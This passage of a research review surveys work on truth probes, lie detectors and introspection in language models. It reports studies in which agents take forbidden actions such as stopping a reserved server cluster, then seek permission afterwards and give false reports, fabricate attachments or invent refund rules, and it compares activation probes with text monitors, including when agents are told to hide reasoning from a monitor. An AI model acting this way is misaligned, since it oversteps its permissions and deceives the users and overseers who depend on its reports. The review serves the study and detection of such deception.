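K also measures only ranking, which is weaker than what we usually mean by knowing something. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.08. Both scored higher than the wrong answers, but both were below 0.5, which means the probe rated each as more likely wrong than right.

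Withheld information can also be easy to recover. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Methods that read the model's internals recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its outputs.

### Truth, or something that goes with it

All these probes may be detecting something other than what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The classifier was right 81–83% of the time on ordinary scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37–41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

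That is worse than guessing. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would be correct about 18% of the time, because it would get most of the negated sentences backwards. This one seems to have responded partly to whether the terms in a sentence belong together, as the earth, the sun and orbiting do. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to its training data raised its accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

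Researchers can fix this particular failure. *Truth is universal* reports a classifier, designed to handle negation, that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more general problem. Training a probe on labels requires statements whose truth is settled, and most of the true ones are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected either of those properties instead of truth would score just as well.

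Training a probe for consistency instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If most people believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation, so a probe that detects "most people believe this" also achieves a low CCS loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

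More recent results point the same way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its statements are true. If so, a false association that the model recalls easily could look true in its internal states. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

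In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of the beliefs shown in their written reasoning. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

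The first is accuracy: the state should usually be right about matters on which we expect the model to be right, because one reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its successes. The model doesn't have to be right about everything, just as someone learning to interpret an unknown language would assume that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy.

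The second is coherence. If a probe indicates that a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should also indicate that the model represents the negation as false. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its result for "A and B" should be consistent with its results for A and for B. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't represent it as both even and odd. Ren and colleagues found that larger models' answers pass consistency checks more often, but they didn't check the models' activations.

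Uniformity, the third condition, requires that the same method of reading a model's internal state work across subjects, so that researchers can use it where they don't know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some evidence against uniformity from a 2023 study, in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. The direction in Gemma 3 that reversed during a conversation about consciousness is a similar case, although Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time.

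Finally, the model must use the state as a belief when it decides what to write. Suppose someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

The quirky models meet some of these standards better than others. The probes are fairly accurate, even on Bob's hardest questions. There is also some evidence of coherence. Varying the wording of the questions to one base model, Mistral 7B, lowered the share that the best probe recovered only from 87% to 83%, although it lowered the share for CCS from 67% to about zero. Uniformity across subjects is still an open question because Mallen and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so the direction that works for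 sums might not work for cities.

The hardest thing to establish is that a model uses the information it represents. To answer a sum as Bob does, a model probably has to work out the true total first, so it has a reason to represent it. But whether a city lies east of Greenwich has nothing to do with whether it lies north of the equator, so a model could answer Bob's hemisphere questions without using the correct answers. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on those questions.

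Mallen and colleagues tested whether the directions they found affect what the models write. Directions computed as a difference between averages, as is common in steering, influenced the output far more than those of standard supervised probes. But the most accurate probe was a standard supervised one, so the direction from which researchers can best read the answer may not be the one the model relies on. Marks and Tegmark also changed activations to see whether a model would then judge true statements false, and found that directions computed from averages worked better.

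The other main results rest on decoding alone. Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Gekhman and colleagues read information from activations without changing them to see what the model would do. The same is true of the comparison Casper describes. These findings show that the information is present, but not that the model represents it in the sense of using it. One could test this for the Volvo question by pushing Gemma's activations along the probe's direction while it answers and checking whether "Volvo Buses" becomes more likely. Liu tried something similar with another probe in a thesis, and found it more effective at lowering the model's confidence in wrong answers than at driving the model towards correct ones.

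## Do models knowingly give false reports, and does this show inside them first?

An agent that has broken a rule may well gain from hiding it, unlike a model that mistakenly names the wrong maker of a bus. The agent's log also records what the agent read and then did. In 2026, several research groups searched such logs for reports that the agents should have known were false. Some also checked whether signs of these false reports appeared beforehand in the agents' activations.

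### Acting first and asking permission afterwards

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 24 kinds of simulated office task, such as cutting a cloud bill or deploying a software fix. Each task had two versions that differed only in one fact, such as whether a group of servers was free or reserved by another team, which determined whether the obvious action was authorised. Both versions used the same random seed, so any systematic difference in behaviour came from that fact. The simulated tools carried out forbidden commands as well as allowed ones.

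In one episode, the model Muse Glimmer had to bring a monthly cloud bill of $8,240 below $5,000. Stopping one cluster of servers would save $3,400, which was enough. The model read that another team had reserved the cluster and that stopping it was not allowed, but stopped it anyway, twice. It then wrote in its reasoning that this violated policy, and asked the owner for permission as if the cluster were still running. The owner refused. In its final report, the model told the user that the bill couldn't be brought below the limit because the owner had denied the request, and didn't mention that the cluster was already off.

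Fayyazi and colleagues call this retroactive permission laundering. It can also happen when the owner agrees. In another episode, Gemma 4 stopped two clusters, got approval afterwards, and reported the approval as if it had come first.

Gemma broke the rule most often, in 13% of the episodes where it had read the deciding fact, and Qwen3.8 least often, in 2%. But after breaking the rule, Gemma gave a false report only 5% of the time and gpt-oss 7%, compared with 46% for Qwen and 71% for Muse. A larger set contained 1,081 violations by Muse, Gemma and gpt-oss, all committed after the agent had read the deciding fact. In this set, the report was false in 70% of the cases where the agent had asked permission after the violation and in 8% of the others.

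Differences between the models inflate that contrast. Muse asked afterwards in 43% of its violations, and it misreported about 70% of its violations whether or not it had asked. Gemma and gpt-oss rarely asked or misreported, but their false reports were 11 to 23 times as common when they had asked. When Fayyazi and colleagues compared only violations by the same model in the same kind of task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request, down from almost 9 times. A late request is therefore a good warning sign for Gemma and gpt-oss but a poor one for Muse, which misreports most often.

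The simulated environment recorded the violations, and another language model judged whether each report was false by comparing it with the log. When this judge called a report false, it was right about nine times in ten. It was much less reliable when it called a report candid. In an audit of the main experiment, 10 of 19 such reports were not candid, typically because they mentioned a refused request but hid the completed action. False reports were therefore probably undercounted, though the auditor was also a language model.

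Forgetting explains few of these false reports. When the researchers pasted the true log of actions into the conversation just before the report, the share of reports that were false after a late request fell only from 80% to 71%.

Fayyazi and colleagues also examined published transcripts of four commercial models handling airline customers. In 26% of 227 booking changes that broke the airline's policy, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. It never did so before the 667 allowed changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, said on 15 May that a booking made on 12 May was less than 24 hours old, and then refunded it. This is weaker evidence of lying, because an agent that had miscounted the days would sincerely say the same thing and grant the refund. The absence of such false statements before allowed changes is also partly expected, since an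 agent can usually justify an allowed change by telling the truth.

### What the activations forecast

Fayyazi and colleagues fitted linear probes to the residual stream at three moments: just after the agent read the deciding fact, after it had reasoned about an action but before it wrote the command, and just before it wrote its report. The second probe's examples included cases where the same command was authorised, so detecting a risky command wasn't enough to succeed. They also computed AUROC within each model and kind of task, so detecting the task couldn't raise the score.

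The researchers compared the probes with two monitors that read text: a classifier trained on the words of earlier transcripts, and a language model that read the agent's history and written reasoning without any training on the task. They preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before the data existed.

| Forecast | Probe | Text classifier | Model reading the reasoning |
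|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Violation, just before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| – compared only with other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| – compared only with the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| False report, no special instructions | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| False report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

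The probe's AUROC of 0.94 just before the action is strong, but both text monitors did about as well. The researchers had preregistered that the probe would beat each of them, and neither test passed. The language-model monitor scored only about a third of the violation cases, and on those it beat the probe by 0.022. By this point the agent has usually written out its plan, so a monitor can read it. The text monitors were also better than the probe at telling a forbidden action from the same action when authorised, because the permission is written in the transcript.

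The probe beat both text monitors just after the agent read the deciding fact, before there was a written plan for them to read. But its score of 0.58 was close to guessing, and two actions before the violation the text classifier was ahead again, by 0.71 to 0.66. Before the agent reads the deciding fact, no monitor can predict which version the agent is in, because the two versions are still identical.

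For false reports, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on the 1,081 violations. The researchers scored only the probe on that set, so we can't tell from this figure whether reading the text would have worked better. Two more preregistered tests failed on the data where they compared the probe, the language model and the text classifier. The probe didn't reliably beat the language model across all conditions, and adding the probe's score to the text classifier didn't improve the classifier.

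In one preregistered test of false reports, the probe did beat the language model, by 0.16, when the prompt warned that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions. It beat the trained text classifier by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Internal signals may therefore be most useful when an agent has a reason to hide its reasoning, though their advantage depends on which text monitor they are compared with.

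The probe's performance also varied by type of false report and by model. It could forecast false reports that followed a late request, but its AUROC for the others was 0.56, close to chance. It did best on Gemma (0.87), which rarely misreports, and worst on Muse (0.59).

The probe also didn't find a general direction for lying. Two versions fitted to different parts of the data pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of −0.02, and pushing activations along the probe's direction didn't make reports more honest. The researchers found a more useful direction by having the agent write several reports from the same point in an episode and subtracting the average activations of the false reports from those of the honest ones. Steering Muse along this direction reduced false reports after a late request from 71% to 44%, and from 77% to 52% in a replication, while a random direction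 had almost no effect. The steering also garbled some reports, and it didn't help in episodes where the false reports took other forms.

Preventing the violation worked better than correcting the report. In the most successful arrangement, the system steered the agent the first time the probe raised an alarm, and from then on asked an approver before running any flagged action. Gemma's violations fell from 70% to 9% of the forbidden tasks, with almost all its authorised work intact, but gpt-oss's fell only from 78% to 60%. Across Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen, violations that the agent then misreported fell from 9.6% to 1.1% of episodes. In a test that changed a single turn, an alarm based on the agent's written reasoning prevented about as many violations as the probe, but the probe needed roughly a billionth of the computation.

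### Evidence from other agents

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* reports a much earlier warning. Its agent, Qwen3-14B, received tasks it couldn't complete as asked, for instance because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent then either admitted this or did something like inventing the missing file. A detector that read the agent's activations separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.89 just before the step that revealed the outcome. The AUROC was 0.90 when the detector ignored the last seven steps before that one.

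Those windows count back from a step that can be identified only afterwards. A live monitor has to count forward from the start, and measured that way, the average AUROC was 0.51 after one step and 0.80 after ten. The study also has no text monitor for comparison, so the agent's own words might have given the same warning. Its labels describe what the agent did, so the detector might respond to something that often precedes fabrication, such as repeated failed searches, rather than to a plan to deceive. Steering turned 121 of 216 flagged episodes that would have ended in deception into honest ones, so the signal affects the outcome, whatever it represents.

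A model can't lie about a fact it doesn't know, so *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks what the model knows. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, the model plays a customer-service agent. Before the conversation, the model reads the company's policy and the customer's record and says, in a neutral setting, what the customer is owed. If it answers correctly, it receives a business goal that conflicts with the customer's claim, but no instruction to lie. For example, the agent may invent a rule about opened packages when the customer is owed a refund to the original card.

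Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never made false claims under this incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in just over half of cases. The 18 models made false claims about 24% of the time on average, and about 69% of the time when the prompt told them to deny the claim and give a false explanation. With suspicious customers, this instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 9% to 88%, so it would lie when told to but seldom did so for the incentive alone.

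The researchers also varied how readily the simulated customer trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies told without instruction succeeded about 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones, yet the models lied equally often to both. They may not have been taking the customer's beliefs into account, or they may have had no way to tell how trusting the customer was, since they were never told directly.

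A small pilot study measured how far the activations of two of the models favoured "yes" over "no" when the models were asked whether a customer was eligible. An instruction to deny eligibility lowered this measure at the moment of answering. One would expect this drop in any model about to write "no", whether or not it still represented the customer as eligible.

*AgentDecept* tests newer models on everyday errands in simulated apps, under pressures such as an order from a superior or a damaged file. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem. A language model compared each report with what the agent had already observed, without judging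 intent. Among runs that received a clear verdict, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled its user in 24.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0%, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. These results come close to showing that the agents knew their reports were false, but don't establish it.

The 2025 benchmark *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, tests lie detectors. It counts any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. According to *AgentDecept*, this benchmark and a 2026 follow-up found that detectors' performance depends on the setting and the type of lie. A probe that detects laundered permissions may therefore miss a fabricated email attachment.

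### Reflex, role-play or changed beliefs

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are scarce. Behaviour that looks like strategic deception often has a more innocent explanation.

The false report may be a reflex, like the conditioned deception described earlier. After a late request, a refusal ending "Do not proceed" is often among the last things in the agent's context. Reports that follow a refusal usually say that the work couldn't be done, and the agent may be continuing that pattern. The paired tasks can't rule this out, because they vary whether the action is authorised but not whether the report could fool its reader. Most of the false reports persisted even when the researchers pasted the true log into the user's own message. This supports the reflex explanation, because the user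 apparently had the evidence and an agent lying tactically would have had little reason to continue.

Another possibility is that the model is role-playing, and writes a character's lies without trying to fool the reader. In one prompt from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

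An early version of a dataset from *Liars' Bench* raises a similar doubt. In it, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that the correct answer will help to build a biological weapon. The prompt allows only a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Because it disclosed this immediately, the wrong answer was probably an attempt to refuse within the rules.

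Fayyazi and colleagues' agents also play a role, as operations assistants at invented companies, and the experiment doesn't establish whether they took the setting to be real. But their rules require them to ask permission before risky actions, and to stop and explain if they can't finish a task within their constraints. An agent that played this role well would report truthfully, so role-play is a weaker explanation for false reports here than in MASK, where the character is given something to hide.

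The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When Gemini says "I am Qwen" after the first prompt, it may be honestly reporting a false belief. This is a problem for KnownLieBench, which establishes what a model concludes in a neutral setting and assumes that the model still believes it after reading the business goal. *Liars' Bench* doesn't have to prove that the model intends to mislead, but it too has to establish what the model believes when it answers.

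The paired tasks give stronger evidence, because the deciding fact, the action and the report all occur in one episode. But a later event could still change the agent's view of what happened. In the episode with the cloud bill, Muse's reasoning after the refusal was only "Denied. So we cannot stop dev-lighthouse", as if the cluster were still running. There is much better evidence of a knowing falsehood in another episode, where Muse deployed software with a colleague's private key. Just before one of its false reports, Muse stated in its reasoning that the deployment had already happened and considered whether to say so.

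An agent may also read a fact without retaining it. At the moment of the violation, a probe could recover the deciding fact from Muse's activations in 94% of cases, but from those of gpt-oss in only 3%, although gpt-oss had written something about permissions in 91% of its cases. A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, but an experiment with a reporting form supports the same interpretation. The form asked the agent to back each claim with evidence and to list anything that wasn't permitted. With the form, Muse's false reports fell from 80% to 31%, as one might expect if it had registered its violations, while those of gpt-oss rose from 16% to 42%. In one case, gpt-oss had used a colleague's token and left this out of its original report, but on the form it stated that no step had involved a policy violation. If gpt-oss had never registered the violation, that statement was sincere.

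### Intentions and algorithms

Detecting deception with a probe is difficult partly because "deceptive" describes an intention, whereas a probe examines a computation. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so knowing two helps us infer the third. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside.

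This works for dogs because we know roughly what they want. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and its apparent beliefs can change with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, its statements are its only actions, so when two of them conflict, there may be no other evidence of which one it believes. Agents provide better evidence because their actions can contradict their reports.

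An algorithmic description gives the steps of computation that produced an output, while an intentional description explains the output by beliefs and goals. The two can differ. For example, "It wanted the user to think the cluster was running" might correctly predict what an agent does in many situations, even though a different computation produces the behaviour in each. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary for one. An agent may therefore have lied even if a probe finds nothing, and a probe that forecasts false reports may be detecting a signal unrelated to intention.

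Fayyazi and colleagues interpret their violation probe as detecting the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. Some evidence for this comes from attacks in which someone hides an instruction in a document or tool output and signs it with the user's name. In their reasoning, the agents usually treated such instructions as the user's own, and the probe flagged only 7% to 9% of the resulting actions. This could mean that the probe tracks what the agent takes to be authorised, or just that it works poorly on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers left one family of tasks out of the training data, the probe's AUROC on that family was 0.90 for access rights but only 0.64 for rules about budgets and service levels.

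Smith and colleagues consider using the agent's written reasoning to label examples, since current models usually spell out complex deception there. These labels are fairly clear, but a probe trained on them may learn to recognise talk of deception and then fail on an agent that deceives without writing about it.

### Four mistaken inferences

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four ways of reading too much into deceptive-looking behaviour and tests each on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. It introduces them with the example of a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade illegally and keep this secret, although nothing in it favours secrecy.

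*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had made that choice earlier. Shkolnikov asked the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When asked later, the models named options across the whole range. When the prompt instead assigned them a secret option, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

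The paired tasks avoid this mistake about the violation, because the log records it and the probe reads the activations before the report exists. But they don't show that the agent had already decided to lie. While building their steering direction, Fayyazi and colleagues found 87 episodes in which the agent wrote both honest and false reports from the same state. In those episodes, the random choice of tokens during the report determined whether it was honest or false.

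That randomness can also lead to *selection misattribution*, in which researchers mistake a randomly sampled false answer for the model's preference. Shkolnikov showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. Even when a model favoured the correct answer, random sampling sometimes produced the false one. The paired tasks used random sampling too, so any single false report might be due to chance. A rate of 70% is harder to explain that way, although an early word can constrain the rest of a report, as "Pluto is the" does. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* largely avoids the problem because its agent always chose the most probable token.

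A model may also favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Mistaking this for deceit is called *utility misattribution*. To check for it, Shkolnikov used a scenario in which a trading agent had acted on a tip about a merger and had to tell its manager whether it had received inside information. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew. Gemma favoured concealment by 33 percentage points more when the manager didn't know, and Qwen by 13 points more. This is direct evidence that what a reader knows can affect whether a model conceals something, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when questions were phrased positively, and only 8 and 1 when they were phrased negatively.

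The paired tasks don't include such a test. It would require another version in which the agent knows that the user has already seen that the cluster is off.

Finally, *emergence misattribution* is crediting a model with inventing a strategy that it may have taken from its prompt or training. Shkolnikov gave the trading agent an objective and a reason to hide the tip. Another condition added an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so a motive alone was much less effective than a motive with a ready-made plan. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't suggest in their prompts that the model ask for permission after the fact or deny a completed action. The model therefore didn't get these tactics from the prompt, but it could have learned them from its training data.

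Shkolnikov holds that a model has agency in its deception only if the objective behind it is the model's own, and no experiment has yet shown this. But a model can knowingly give a false report without meeting that standard. An employee who lies on a manager's orders still knows the statement is false, and Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from someone else.

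## Can a model report its own internal states accurately?

A model can reliably report an internal state accurately only if information about that state reaches the computation that produces the report. This seems not to happen for some internal states, and the best-known example is mental arithmetic.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model then writes 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

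The model's account is false, but nothing suggests a motive, since both methods give 95 and the model gains nothing by naming the wrong one. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on sums rewarded whatever internal shortcuts gave the right answer, while the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. Nothing in this training required the explanation to draw on the shortcuts. Anthropic's tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so it can't rule out some carrying as well, but the routes it found are not the ones the model described.

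### Predicting one's own behaviour

Early tests of self-knowledge asked models about their behaviour rather than how they produced it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second letter or whether it would be an even number. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

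Models not trained to predict their own behaviour did so about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. But any observer could learn a model's habits from its past behaviour, so Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it after this training, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions shifted to match.

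The ability was narrow. Models couldn't predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help them with other tasks that require self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues also suggest a simple mechanism, in which the model internally works out what it would answer and then reads off a property such as the second letter. A model could predict this way that its answer to 36 + 59 would be odd and still be unable to report how it adds.

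A model may also predict itself well just because it resembles itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of them grammatical, and measured a model's preference directly:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues also asked the model which of two sentences was better English. If it used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one with the same design trained from different random starting weights. They found no such advantage, either here or in a similar test on predicting words. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same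 model added nothing further. They didn't train their models to predict themselves, so the result doesn't refute the 2024 finding. But it does offer another explanation for that finding, which may reflect how different Llama and GPT-4o are.

A model can sometimes produce a report that looks like introspection from the visible text alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which models reported their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. Their reports followed the style of the text they had just written rather than the actual setting. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as accurately.

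### Inserting a concept

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey created the state himself. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average for other words, which left a vector for bread. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added the vector to the residual stream while the model read the question and answered it.

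To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the vector inserted about two thirds of the way through the network, at the best strength. With no insertion, the publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

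Lindsey tested several less interesting explanations. The vectors might push the model towards "yes" in general, but they didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". A bread vector might also make the model mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be one way to do so. But when Lindsey also let the model discuss any concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still reported injected thoughts in 18% of trials. The model detected random vectors less often, only 9 of 100 even at a much greater strength.

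Most trials still failed. After one insertion of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Even successful reports contained details that nobody could verify, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested introspection indirectly. He wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a question, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he inserted the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Inserting the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore based its judgement partly on its earlier activations. The reason it gave was still false, because Lindsey had supplied the word.

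### What later experiments found

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on open models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, and examined how the ability arises.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports a thought when there is one | Reports a thought when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| trained only to predict text | about 40% | 42.3% |
| after further training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
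| the assistant, with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version can't distinguish the two cases, so its 40% figure is meaningless. In another family of models, the ability first appeared when developers trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. Training them to imitate good answers wasn't enough. The last row is relevant to honesty because removing the direction that makes the model decline requests revealed that it could detect far more insertions than it reported. The paper's proposed explanation is that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts.

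Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default the model denied that anyone had inserted a concept earlier in the conversation, but its residual stream carried a clear signal of the insertion. This signal weakened in the final layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to insertions rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also gave 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had inserted, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification.

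A model's ability to notice a disturbance in its internal states is separate from its ability to name it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that the two abilities depend on largely different layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models often detect something unusual but cannot identify the concept, and then guess a common word.

Locating a disturbance may take even less self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had a model read nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end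 of its text-prediction training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

The model thus learned to report information that had been easy to read from its activations long before. Even before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, because the architecture carries traces of a disturbance forward. The fully trained model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer. Half of the disturbances were in random, meaningless directions, and the model must have located at least 79% of these to score 89.6% overall, so success on this task doesn't require understanding what a disturbance means.

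A state can also affect behaviour and still go unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) inserted states associated with pain into models. These states changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could read them at the point where the answer forms. A model could also be trained to name them without error. Without such training, the models' reports barely differed from those in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

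### A detector or knowledge of oneself?

Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers inside it exceed a threshold. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but few people would say that it knows anything about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use an example like this to argue that accurate reports don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require the report to draw on internal information that one couldn't get from the input, which they call privileged access. They also require it to come from a state that represents another of the model's states, as in "my answer was a guess", which they call second-order computation.

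Some well-known results fail to establish even privileged access. In one earlier experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple probe given only the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well.

Concept insertion establishes privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the insertion. But in Lindsey's trials, something was unusual only when the model's activations had been altered, so the model could have been detecting either the alteration or just that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were an injected thought and nothing, Llama 3.1 70B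 and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Neither option was quite right, but when the researchers added the option of a manipulated prompt, Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen mostly reported no manipulation.

The result supports the idea that these models detect irregularity in general. It doesn't prove that they lack introspection, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that it does. A person can be aware of a thought without knowing what put it there. Nor would passing the test be enough, since a model could do that with two ordinary detectors. They ask for evidence of other kinds:

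- The internal state should respond as widely as its supposed content implies. If it represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- Other parts of the network should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to express doubt about an answer.
- It should follow the supposed content and not a cue that usually comes with it. If insertions usually make activations larger, researchers should test insertions that don't, and large activations without an insertion.

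They also want to see inside the network a process for monitoring that researchers can separate from the process it monitors.

Some of this evidence exists. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that different concepts excite different early features, which then suppress a common set of later features that produce the default "no". The mechanism therefore responds to many kinds of disturbance, as the first test requires. Lindsey's experiment with the unintended word comes closest to meeting the second test, because the model used its earlier state to judge whether it had meant to say the word. But the model may only have compared the word with concepts already active in its network, without representing any of them as its own intention.

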